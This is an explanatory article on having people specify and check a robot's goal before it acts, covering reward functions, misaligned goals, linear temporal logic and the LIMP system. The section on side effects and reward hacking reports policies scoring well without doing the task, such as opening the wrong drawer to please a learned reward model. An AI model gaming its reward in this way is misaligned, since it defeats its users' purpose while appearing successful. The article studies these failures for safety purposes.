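# Having people specify and check a robot's goal before it acts

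## Robot objectives and how they go wrong

A robot's objective is the goal its software uses to choose its movements. It may be a destination, a set of conditions or a formula that scores every possible motion. A robot whose motors and software work properly can meet its objective exactly and still do damage if that objective differs from what the person who set the task wanted. One proposed safeguard is human-in-the-loop specification, in which the user helps to state the objective explicitly and approves it before the robot moves.

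### From an objective to a movement

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting close by. The user wants the cup to stay upright, travel low over the table, and keep its distance from the laptop and the person. Robotics researchers have worked with versions of this task for years. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, imagined an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet at an angle that will spill the coffee. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated almost exactly the scene above and added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker that don't matter to the user.

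The software describes the scene at any instant with a list of numbers called the state. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used nineteen numbers for a similar coffee task, covering the position and rotation of the arm's hand, the table, the laptop and the person. An action is anything the robot can do next, such as applying a certain torque at each joint, and it changes the state. The sequence of states from picking up the cup to setting it down is a trajectory.

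Either a planner or a policy can choose a robot's actions. A planner is a program that searches possible trajectories for a task and picks the best one it finds. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and is now often a neural network that engineers have trained by rewarding good attempts. The objective guides a planner at the time of the task, but shapes a trained policy earlier, during training.

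A robot's software needs a measure of better and worse, which it can build only from quantities it can compute, called features. Merker and colleagues use four for the coffee task: the hand's horizontal distance to the laptop, its horizontal distance to the person, its height above the table, and how closely its vertical axis lines up with true vertical, which stands in for an upright cup. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines a laptop feature as the larger of 0.3 − d and 0, where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the hand and the laptop. The feature is zero beyond 30 centimetres and rises to 0.3 when the hand is directly above the laptop.

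A reward function turns the features into a single number for each state. Merker and colleagues use a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + w₄φ₄(s)

Here s is the state, each φ is the value of one feature in that state, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts and whether it raises or lowers R. The planner looks for the trajectory with the highest total R.

An example with invented figures shows how the weights work. Suppose the arm loses one point per time step, to discourage slow movement, and the laptop feature above carries a penalty. The direct path takes 20 steps and crosses the laptop, with a laptop feature total of 1.0. A detour takes 26 steps and never comes within 30 centimetres of the laptop.

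| Penalty per unit of the laptop feature | Total for direct path | Total for detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −26 | direct path |
| 5 | −25 | −26 | direct path |
| 10 | −30 | −26 | detour |

The arm's choice changes when the penalty reaches 6. At a penalty of 5, the arm still carries the coffee over the laptop, even though the objective includes the laptop.

### The true objective and the stated goal

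The true objective is what the user wants, including what they have not said or thought of. The stated goal is the explicit version of that objective that the robot works from. In the coffee task, it consists of four features and their weights. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) modeled the difference between the two in a set of small test worlds laid out as grids. Each world has a reward function, which the software agent observes, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, which scores it by what the designers wanted. When the two functions differ, Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem.

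They also point out that outside a test world, the designer cannot look up the performance function, which is only implicit in the behaviour they hope for. Losey and colleagues make the easier assumption that the human knows the right weights and only the robot does not. Both descriptions partly fit the coffee task. The user knows that the cup should stay upright, but may not have thought about the laptop until the arm is above it. Much of the case for having users check a goal depends on which situation is more common.

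Sometimes the user knows what they want but the robot cannot represent it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose user wants cups kept close to the table. The robot's designers gave it no feature for distance to the table, so no weighting of its existing features can express that preference.

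The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised the worry that a machine might pursue a goal people did not intend in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants wishes, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that when people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

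Wiener's sentence applies to machines that act so fast, and so irrevocably, that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. A stop button doesn't help someone who finds out too late that they should have pressed it. Most robot arms are slow compared with computers, but spilling coffee on a keyboard is hard to reverse, and a user who looks up when the cup tips is too late to prevent it.

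### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways that designers can easily write a wrong objective. One is to overlook negative side effects. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot knocks over the vase because the reward covers only the box. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the designer may not be able to list every possible disruption. Anything the reward function leaves out has no value in it, so the robot will destroy that thing to save even a tiny amount of time. The coffee-carrying arm, for example, takes the cup over the laptop to save six steps when the penalty for doing so is zero.

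A property is any aspect of the world or of the robot's behaviour that the user cares about. An omission is a property that belongs to the true objective but is missing from the stated goal. A side effect is a change that the robot causes to a property its stated goal does not mention.

In reward hacking, the goal covers the task, but the robot finds a way to score well that defeats the task's purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simple example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case on a real arm. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a neural network that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has done what the instruction says. Opening a different drawer looked enough like progress to score far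 better than most failures. The starting policy had received supervised training, but no training against a learned reward. In 120 trials on the physical arm, it opened the right drawer 10.8% of the time and failed by opening the wrong one 8.3% of the time. After training against Robometer, these figures rose to 17.5% and 24.2%. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete reached 20.0% and 10.0%. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two kinds of training is about 14 points, with a wide margin of error of roughly 4 to 25 points, though the simulated runs also show a difference in the same direction.

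That training raised the success rate, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether the user was better off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats a formal definition under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Whether the training lowered the true reward here depends on how much the user minds a wrongly opened drawer. On the hardware figures, a user who minds that half as much as they value opening the right drawer is slightly worse off after the training.

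The coffee task has a similar weakness. Merker and colleagues' uprightness feature measures the angle of the robot's hand. If the cup slips and tilts in the grip, the robot can spill the coffee and still get a full score for uprightness because its hand is vertical.

Side effects and reward hacking both come from a misaligned goal, which is a stated goal that some possible plan satisfies without satisfying the true objective. Because the plan only has to be possible, a robot can have a misaligned goal for months without causing harm, until someone leaves a laptop in its path, for example.

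### The user's part in the goal

Robometer's standard of success is stored in the parameters of a neural network, so a user can't read it or object to a specific part of it. Human-in-the-loop specification needs a stated goal that a person can read. This might be a list of features with their weights, a goal predicate (a true-or-false condition such as "the cup is on the desk"), or a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The user helps write the goal and then does a goal check, in which they read, correct or approve the stated goal, or a preview of what it leads to, before the robot acts. For the coffee task, the check could be a simple screen that lists an upright cup and 30 centimetres' clearance from the laptop, and the user could notice that the list leaves out the person at the table.

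Supervising a robot while it moves differs from checking its goal beforehand. Losey and colleagues let people push the arm when it carries the cup badly, and their software uses each push to infer the weights in the robot's objective and adjust the rest of the motion. In their user studies, the robot began with an incorrect objective and participants had to intervene partway through the task. Such corrections work when the error is visible and develops slowly. In a goal check, the user judges the motion before it starts, from a written goal or a preview, and has to imagine whatever these leave out.

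Specifying and checking a goal also differs from learning one from demonstrations alone. In that approach, the user guides the robot's arm through the task and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the motion. Usually, many reward functions explain it equally well. Hwang and colleagues describe a single curved path past a laptop and a person, from which a robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. Their simulated users could want more of, want less of or not care about each of five features, which gives 242 distinct sets of preferences. Adding words helps only if the words are clear. "Stay away", for example, does not specify what to stay away from. A learned reward function can still serve as a stated goal if someone puts it into a readable form and the user can correct it. Otherwise, the user does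 not know what the robot learned from the demonstration.

The last related practice is formal checking of the software, for which systems engineering distinguishes verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference on AI safety, defines a specification as a specific definition of the behaviour that a system should have. Verification gives grounds for believing that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). The document deals mainly with general-purpose AI, but the distinction applies equally to robots. An engineer may prove that the arm's hand never comes within 30 centimetres of the laptop, but even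 a flawless proof does not show that the person at the table is safe if the specification leaves them out.

A goal check validates only the specification, so the finished robot needs to be examined too. A user can approve a good goal for the coffee task and still end up with a wet laptop because the planner has a bug. Song and colleagues are also cautious about how much validating the specification can achieve. They write that even for one person with fixed and well-defined preferences, a subtle error can give unacceptable results if the system optimises rigidly for the literal specification, and that real preferences shift with context and sometimes contradict each other.

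## The argument that checking the goal reduces risk

The case for a goal check rests on four premises:

1. Much unintended behaviour comes from a wrong goal, and not only from poor sensing or movement.
2. The robot's behaviour follows the stated goal.
3. A user who checks the goal notices its errors and rarely spoils a correct one.
4. What matters to the user is in the goal, or the user notices that it is missing.

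Together, the premises imply that checking a robot's goal will reduce the unwanted damage it does. Each premise can fail separately. If most accidents come from a slipping gripper, a better goal will prevent few of them. If the robot's movements don't depend on the stated goal, correcting it won't change what the robot does. A user who misreads the goal can approve a bad one or make a good one worse. And if nobody thought of the laptop, the robot can still spill coffee on it even when every line of the goal is right.

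### What makes a goal wrong

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, gave a formal definition of a misaligned goal. They worked in classical planning, where a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, adds some facts and removes others. A goal is also a set of facts, and a plan achieves it if all of them are true at the end. The definition uses these symbols:

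- Gᴴ is the goal that the user states.
- G* is the user's true goal.
- Dᴿ is the robot's model of its actions, with what each one requires and changes.
- Iᴿ is the state in which the robot starts.
- π is a sequence of actions, and T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) is the set of facts that hold after the robot has carried it out.

The stated goal is misaligned if there is at least one π for which

T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

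Here ⊇ means "contains every fact in", and ⊉ means that at least one fact is missing.

Their example is a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The user wants tea from good leaves, but some poor leaves lie at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, closer to the robot. The shortest plan uses those:

- Gᴴ = {tea is made}
- G* = {tea is made, good leaves used}
- Result of the shortest plan = {tea is made, poor leaves used}

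The result contains all of Gᴴ but not all of G*, so the goal is misaligned. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applies the same definition to a banking chatbot whose user asks it to pay the rent. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees, but the user wanted to pay by credit card at the end of the month.

Whether a goal is misaligned depends on the kitchen and the robot as well as on the goal's wording. If someone throws out the poor leaves, "tea is made" no longer allows this particular mistake. Giving the robot a new ability can turn a harmless goal into a misaligned one, because extra actions add possible plans and take none away. A user's earlier approval may then no longer be reliable. Oddly, the definition also means that a goal the robot cannot achieve is never misaligned, because no plan satisfies it.

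The user in the tea example expected the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take down the good leaves, but didn't know that this robot cannot climb ladders. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider such false beliefs about the robot a main cause of misaligned goals. They argue that asking the user "are you sure this is all you need?" is bound to get a useless answer. Nobody would think to add that the tea must contain water, because nobody imagines tea without it. The same person could easily answer a specific question about water.

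The algorithm therefore has the robot ask about one fact at a time, chosen from the state that the user's plan was supposed to produce. In the tea example, the robot needed an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems it needed none, because it could bring about everything the user expected without finding out which parts mattered. The test conditions were favourable, since the simulated user always answered correctly and the robot had access to the user's beliefs about it.

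### How often the goal is at fault

The best support for the first premise comes from older industrial machinery. *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses incidents in which control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks down 34 of them by primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

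The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?*, a book of industrial accidents, describes a typical case. A plant relied on its ordinary water supply for firefighting. An alarm would sound if the pressure dropped, so that staff could bring in another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as specified, but its designers had specified that it detect low pressure, when they wanted to know whether water was available.

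These figures apply only loosely to robots because HSE did its analysis for the first edition in 1995, the sample is small, and an engineering specification covers more than a goal. Counts from recent robots look quite different, though most concern vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal command directly into robot movements. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) sorted 180 failures and traced 32% to grasping, 18% to the timing of release and placement, and 15% to drift when something blocked the camera's view. Mismatches with the instruction made up 10%, and failures to connect language to the scene another 6%. *Failing Forward* (2026) broke 150 failed episodes of one task into 424 attempts and found that the robot went for the wrong object in 5.2% of them, while grasp failures were the majority.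 *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that even policies that interpreted the task fairly well remained unstable in carrying it out.

The share of failures that involve language rather than physical execution depends heavily on the task. *APT* (2026) tested policies on commands that chain several tasks together. π0.5, a well-known model, failed all 20 of its trials, and every failure involved language. It chose the wrong task or switched at the wrong moment in 12 trials, and misidentified the target within a task in the other 8. *APT*'s proposed policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and only one of its seven failures was physical.

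None of these counts measures wrong goals directly. The experimenters chose the task and scored the robot against it, so a run that completed a badly chosen task would count as a success. In the language failures, the command was right but the robot didn't follow it, which is a problem for the second premise. These failures would become goal errors if the robot first had to write down how it interpreted the command, because a user could then see that it was about to pick up the wrong object.

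Other failures could come from either the goal or its execution. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorts a household robot's failures into ten categories, one of which is collision, and notes that the objects the robot hits are nearly always ones it is not currently focused on. A robot may knock over a vase because it failed to see it, or because nothing in its objective gave the vase any value. An observer can't tell which from the broken vase alone. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) attributes many failures to people and robots holding different assumptions about the world. In one of its scenarios, the instruction presupposes that a cup has enough water in it, and the robot has to weigh the cup to check. This explanation is plausible, but the claim that it accounts for "many" failures is not a count.

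So the premise holds in a modest form. Wrong specifications were the largest single cause in HSE's industrial incidents, while today's robot arms mostly fail at grasping and placing. If engineers improve grasping and nothing else changes, wrong goals will account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Wrong goals also do a different kind of harm, because the robot carries on to the end instead of failing visibly, as it does when it drops a cup. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, lists errors in specifying and interpreting the task as one of six kinds of risk. It points out that when the robot starts from the wrong goal or constraints, every later correctness check and safety monitor works on the wrong task too.

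### When a check lowers the risk

A small model shows how much a user would have to catch for the check to pay off. Let e be the probability that a draft goal is wrong. If it is wrong, the user catches and repairs the error with probability d. If it is right, the user spoils it with probability f, for example by adding a condition that they don't really want. The probability that the goal is wrong after the check is then

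e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts errors the user missed, and the second counts errors the user introduced. The table uses made-up values of d = 0.5 and f = 0.05.

| Draft goal wrong (e) | Missed errors | Introduced errors | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.0725 |

The check lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.14 when drafts are often wrong, and raises it from 0.05 to 0.0725 when they are usually right. It helps only if e is greater than f/(d + f), which is about 0.09 here. The same user can therefore reduce the risk with one goal-writing system and increase it with a better one, without checking any differently.

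There is some reason to think that even experts' first drafts of a goal are often wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at how researchers wrote reward functions for self-driving cars. All eight groups that described their process started with a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them.

Evidence on d and f is harder to interpret. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, found that 21 of 28 participants' robot instructions met both assigned goals before the participants reviewed them, and the number was the same afterwards. This could mean that the review changed nothing or that it introduced as many errors as it removed. In a related test, Sikes and Sreedharan deleted conditions from the goals of planning problems and asked language models to restore them. On average, Gemma added conditions that the user didn't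 want in 17% of its answers, and Qwen did so in 11%. When the models first questioned a third model that played the user, these figures rose to 33% for Gemma and 36% for Qwen.

Asking still helped in some cases. Gemma's fully correct answers on one set of block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's on a set of rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. The experiment illustrates how trying to find what is missing from a goal can also add things that don't belong, but it does not measure f, because all of the goals were incomplete at the start.

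The model treats all errors as equally bad, which understates the benefit of the check if spoiled goals tend to be harmless. Kim and colleagues describe safety rules so rigid that they conflict and leave the planner without a solution. A user who requires too much clearance around the laptop, the person and the edge of the table may get a robot that does not start, and will soon find out why. At e = 0.05, with d and f as before, the check reduces expected harm if a missed error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a spoiled goal.

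Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A user who reads "stay 3 centimetres from the laptop" can see that the number is wrong, but nothing in the text shows them that a line about the person at the table is missing. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, give the example of asking someone to fetch an object while a baby sleeps nearby. Most people would move quietly without being told, so the speaker has never needed to say it, but a robot has to be told.

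For a goal whose only possible errors are omissions, d may be close to zero. If it is zero, the formula reduces to e + (1 − e)f, which is never less than e. With e = 0.20 and f = 0.05, checking raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.24, because the user catches no errors and sometimes spoils a complete goal.

In practice, a draft may contain both kinds of error. Suppose that half of the wrong drafts contain a visible mistake, which the user catches nine times out of ten, and half contain an omission, which the user catches one time in ten. The average d is still 0.5 and the risk after the check is still 0.14, but omissions now account for 0.09 of the 0.10 that comes from missed errors. The average detection rate can therefore seem acceptable even when the check catches few omissions. A study that plants visible mistakes in a goal and counts how many of them people find provides little evidence about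 the fourth premise.

The form of the check also affects d. Leahy and Siu cite earlier work suggesting that people find it harder to validate a robot's policy under a set of constraints than a specific trajectory. A written list of conditions is useful to the robot because it covers many situations at once, but that also makes it hard for a reader to check.

### The argument from control

An explicit goal may be worth having even if its user catches few errors in advance, because it gives them something to edit. When the coffee arm passes over the laptop, the user can add a line about the laptop and leave the rest alone. With a network that turns images and a command straight into movements, they can only reword the command, which may not work, or have someone retrain the network. Similarly, Kim and colleagues want natural-language restrictions turned into explicit, inspectable parts of the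 task because planning software cannot reliably work out what a free-form sentence rules out.

A program can also use the goal to check when the robot should stop. The policy in *APT* sometimes put an object in a box as instructed but then skipped the instruction to close the box. A goal predicate such as "the box is closed" would still be false at that point, so a program with a reliable view of the box could detect that the task was unfinished.

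Finally, a written goal is a record of what the user and the robot's designers agreed on. Researchers do not always keep a record that others can use. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, its discount factor (how much later rewards count), its time step and the conditions that ended a run. For the other nine, details had to come from correspondence with the researchers. Without those details, someone investigating a crash could not easily tell whether the car's objective was bad or the car had failed to carry out a good one.

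This argument doesn't depend on a high d, and it is strongest for tasks that the robot repeats. If an omission causes a spill on Monday, the missing condition can be added to the goal by Tuesday, so e falls over time even if no user ever spots an omission in advance. Correcting the goal afterwards offers much less protection against harm that nobody can undo. A stopping test also has the same faults as the goal, so the tea robot passes its test even with the poor leaves. A record of approval can also work against the user, because someone who approved a list that left out the person at the table may appear to have accepted a risk they never thought about.

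### Learning the objective instead

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quoted Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine and concluded that designers should not fix that purpose in advance. They proposed that the robot start out unsure of the objective and learn it from people as it works. Unlike a robot that is certain of its goal, an uncertain one has a reason to look for signs that the goal is incomplete.

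"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches the human act. Because both gain when the robot acts on the right θ, the human has an incentive to teach the robot, which has an incentive to learn.

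A small example from the paper shows why teaching differs from doing the task well. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00.

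If the person makes two staples, a robot that assumes people always do what is best for them at that moment infers only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in their own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In simulations of a grid-navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only performed the task well.

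Observing people's behaviour is useful for goal checking because it can reveal preferences they would not write down. If a user slides a laptop out of the way whenever the robot's arm approaches, the robot has evidence that the user wants the arm kept away from the laptop, even if no written list mentions it.

But the method shifts the problem of omissions without solving it. The human in the game knows θ completely, so the model excludes users who haven't yet realised what they care about. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the assumption that the human has full information to make much larger versions of the game solvable and to relax the assumption that the human acts rationally. The range of possible values for θ must also be supplied, and it cannot cover preferences about features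 that the robot lacks.

Mechergui and Sreedharan add that people act on their beliefs about the robot. The tea drinker who demonstrates the ladder does so honestly, but is mistaken about the robot.

The two approaches can be combined. The method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) infers goals from actions alone and assumes that people make no mistakes. As future work, the paper proposes that a person state a broad goal and the robot infer from their actions how they want it done. A robot can also treat the stated goal as evidence of what its author wanted, as in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017).

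In the coffee task, the user might approve a goal with an upright cup and 30 centimetres' clearance from the laptop, while the robot stays unsure about everything the goal leaves out and watches how the user behaves around it. This combination weakens the second premise, because if the robot may depart from the approved goal whenever it infers that the user meant something else, approval no longer determines what it will do. A designer can reduce this problem by letting the robot become more cautious based on its own inferences, but requiring it to ask before it removes or relaxes any requirement the user approved.

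## Forms of explicit goal and their hold on behaviour

The form of a stated goal and the software that turns it into movement both affect how firmly the goal controls what a robot does. A planner can reject every route that passes within 30 centimetres of a laptop, whereas a neural network trained with a penalty for passing too close may still sometimes steer the robot too close.

### The coffee task in three forms

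Suppose the arm has to put the cup on a mat at the far side of the table, keeping the cup upright and its hand at least 30 centimetres from the laptop all the way. The person at the table is missing here only to keep the formulas short. As a goal predicate, the task is

on(cup, mat) ∧ upright(cup)

where ∧ means "and". The user can see what has to be true when the robot finishes. The predicate puts no limits on how the robot gets there, so the laptop does not appear in it.

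To find actions that will make the predicate true, a planner needs a model of what each action does and a program that decides from sensor data which conditions hold now. Either can be wrong. For example, the model may predict that opening the gripper will leave the cup standing on the mat, but the cup sticks to a finger and falls over. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, points out that such planners usually treat any fact they have not recorded as false, although failing to detect an object is no evidence that it is absent.

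Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the whole run as a sequence of steps, with certain conditions true at each step. Besides "and" and "not" (¬), it has operators for time:

- G p, "always p", requires p at every step.
- F p, "eventually p", requires p now or at some later step.
- p U q, "p until q", requires q at some step and p at every step before it.

A direct translation of the coffee task is

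F on(cup, mat) ∧ G (upright(cup) ∧ ¬near(laptop))

where near(laptop) is true whenever the hand is within 30 centimetres of the laptop. Unfortunately, "always" has no end. This formula forbids the arm to approach the laptop even next week, when the user wants it to pass them the laptop, and no finished run can prove that the robot has satisfied it. A version with "until" avoids both problems. With safe as shorthand for upright(cup) ∧ ¬near(laptop), it is

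safe U (on(cup, mat) ∧ safe)

The cup must now stay upright, and the hand must stay clear of the laptop, up to and including the moment the cup reaches the mat. After that the arm may do anything, including knocking the cup over on its way back. A reader can easily miss such a difference. In another example, from Quartey, F(kitchen ∧ F fridge) seems to mean "go to the kitchen and then to the fridge", but it also allows the robot to visit the fridge first, as long as it visits the fridge again after the kitchen.

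Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that tracks progress. The "until" formula needs three states, which we can call carrying, done and failed. At each step, the software checks which conditions are true. If the cup is on the mat and everything is safe, the automaton moves from carrying to done. If the cup is not there yet but everything is safe, it stays in carrying. If anything is unsafe, it moves to failed. The planner then looks for a motion that ends in done. Other programs have to find the laptop in a camera image and work out a path around it, and their errors carry over into the plan. LTL also represents time as a series of steps with no set length, so a robot can satisfy the formula even if it takes so long that the coffee goes cold.

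The third form is a reward function. Take the one from the earlier example, with a loss of 1 point per time step and a penalty of 5 per unit of the laptop feature, and add a penalty of 10 for each step in which the cup is tipped. With invented figures, the three forms judge the same motions as follows:

| Motion | Goal predicate | "Until" formula | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path over the laptop, 20 steps, cup upright | satisfied | violated | −25 |
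| Detour, 26 steps, cup upright | satisfied | satisfied | −26 |
| Detour, 26 steps, cup tipped for two steps but upright at the end | satisfied | violated | −46 |

A planner that takes the shortest route satisfying the goal predicate carries the coffee over the laptop, and so does one that maximises the reward. Only the formula forces the planner to go around the laptop. The user can see that the reward function takes the laptop into account, but can't tell from the number 5 whether that is enough to make the robot avoid it, because that depends on the length of the detour.

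The formula is so strict that the planner may find no acceptable plan. If a box blocks part of the table and the best remaining route passes 29 centimetres from the laptop, the formula rules that route out, while under the reward function the robot can still take it with a tiny penalty. Designers often want both kinds of rule in one goal, with strict conditions for the laptop and the person and weights for speed and smoothness.

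### How LIMP turns an instruction into a plan

Few users will write LTL themselves. LIMP (Language Instruction Grounding for Motion Planning) writes it for them from an ordinary sentence and shows them the result in English. The system first appeared in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), and Quartey describes it in more detail. One of the example instructions is "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it". The system handles it in six steps:

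1. A mobile robot has already travelled through the rooms and recorded colour and depth images. Software combines these into a three-dimensional map of surfaces, with no names attached to anything.
2. A large language model, GPT-4, translates the instruction into an LTL formula about objects. Its prompt contains similar sentences with their translations.
3. A second prompt has GPT-4 rewrite the formula with three conditions that match the robot's skills: near, pick and release. GPT-4 also describes each object through its position relative to others, using eight relations such as "in front of" and "between". The result is F(A ∧ F(B ∧ F(C ∧ F D))). A means that the robot is near the toy, B that it has picked the toy up, C that it is near the whiteboard in front of the toy, and D that it has released the toy there.
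4. The user sees a list of the objects and then a list of subgoals in English, and answers yes or no to each list. If the answer is no, the user types a correction and GPT-4 writes a new formula. A fixed set of rules produces the English from the automaton, so GPT-4 has no chance to describe a different formula from the one it wrote.
5. Vision models find every green plush toy and every whiteboard in the stored images and mark them on the map. LIMP then discards each whiteboard that is not in front of a toy.
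6. The planner picks a path through the automaton. For each stretch of driving, it marks the places on the map that would advance the task and the places that would violate the formula. It treats the second kind as obstacles and searches for a route around them.

The user has to inspect both the formula and the map because each can be right while the other is wrong. If there is a whiteboard on either side of the toy, the formula can correctly refer to the one in front while the map marks the wrong one. LIMP determines what "in front" means by comparing positions along one axis of the map, as seen from the map's origin, and a user standing at the other end of the room would consider the other whiteboard to be in front. The formula doesn't show which whiteboard LIMP has chosen. In a longer version of the example, the user adds that the robot should watch out for another robot in front of the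 toy. If GPT-4 drops that clause, the map can show the right toy and whiteboard, but the route can still run into the other robot.

LIMP lets the user inspect both the formula and the map, but correct only the formula, by typing. Quartey reports that the system has no interactive way to correct a misidentified object, and that the object detector's mistakes are the main source of error in this part of the system.

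*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* calls LIMP's plans "correct-by-construction", because the planner builds each plan from the formula and doesn't need to check the finished plan against it. Quartey limits this claim to correctness relative to the formula, the map of objects and the model of the robot's actions. A correct plan can still fail if the formula doesn't express what the user meant or if the robot's movements don't go as the model predicts. For example, the planning algorithm marks the toy as picked up as soon as it adds the picking skill to the plan. LIMP also assumes that nothing has moved since the robot mapped the rooms, and it accepts only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, which rules out an open-ended "always".

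LIMP was tested on 150 instructions in five real environments, and nobody corrected the formulas. A plan counted as a success if it satisfied every constraint in the instruction. LIMP succeeded on about 118 instructions, a total calculated from its percentages for the five groups of instructions. Two other systems that used the same language model succeeded on about 95 and 82. One generated a list of subgoals and the other a program. LIMP's advantage came from instructions with complicated orderings or things to avoid. On the 37 instructions with the most complex orderings, it succeeded 65% of the time, against 35% and 38% for the other two systems.

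So the plan followed the instruction more often when the goal was a formula than when it was a list of subgoals or a program, but about 32 of the 150 instructions still failed, even though the method is correct by construction. LIMP did worse than the subgoal list on instructions that left the robot something to work out, such as putting something a fruit lover would enjoy on the yellow sofa. It succeeded in 76% of these cases, while the subgoal list succeeded in 96%. Quartey also reports that the success rate rose within a few exchanges when the correction dialogue was switched on, which is some evidence that correcting the formula is useful.

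### Language models that write reward functions

A language model can write a reward function much as it writes a formula. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Eureka, a 2023 system. Eureka's language model reads a task description and writes several short programs that each compute a reward from a simulator's state. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program. The language model then receives statistics on how the rewards developed and revises the best program, and the cycle repeats. The programs are explicit goals that anyone who can read code can inspect.

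Code can look right and still reward the wrong thing. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o write reward functions for several simulated worlds. In one, Rescue World, the instruction was for an agent to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to the other, and to avoid danger zones while carrying something. One of the resulting programs contains a "consistency bonus" for picking up the same type of object as the agent last delivered. But the variable for the last delivery is set to a placeholder, −1, with the comment "To be inferred from context", and the program never updates it, so the bonus does nothing to encourage consistency. Someone skimming the program could miss this error, because it contains code for both parts of the instruction.

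In another world, the agent was supposed to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg, but not when handling an apple. To check for this, one program used a variable whose name means "dealing with eggs". But the variable is true whenever any egg has not yet reached the sink, so the agent also loses points near the stool while carrying apples.

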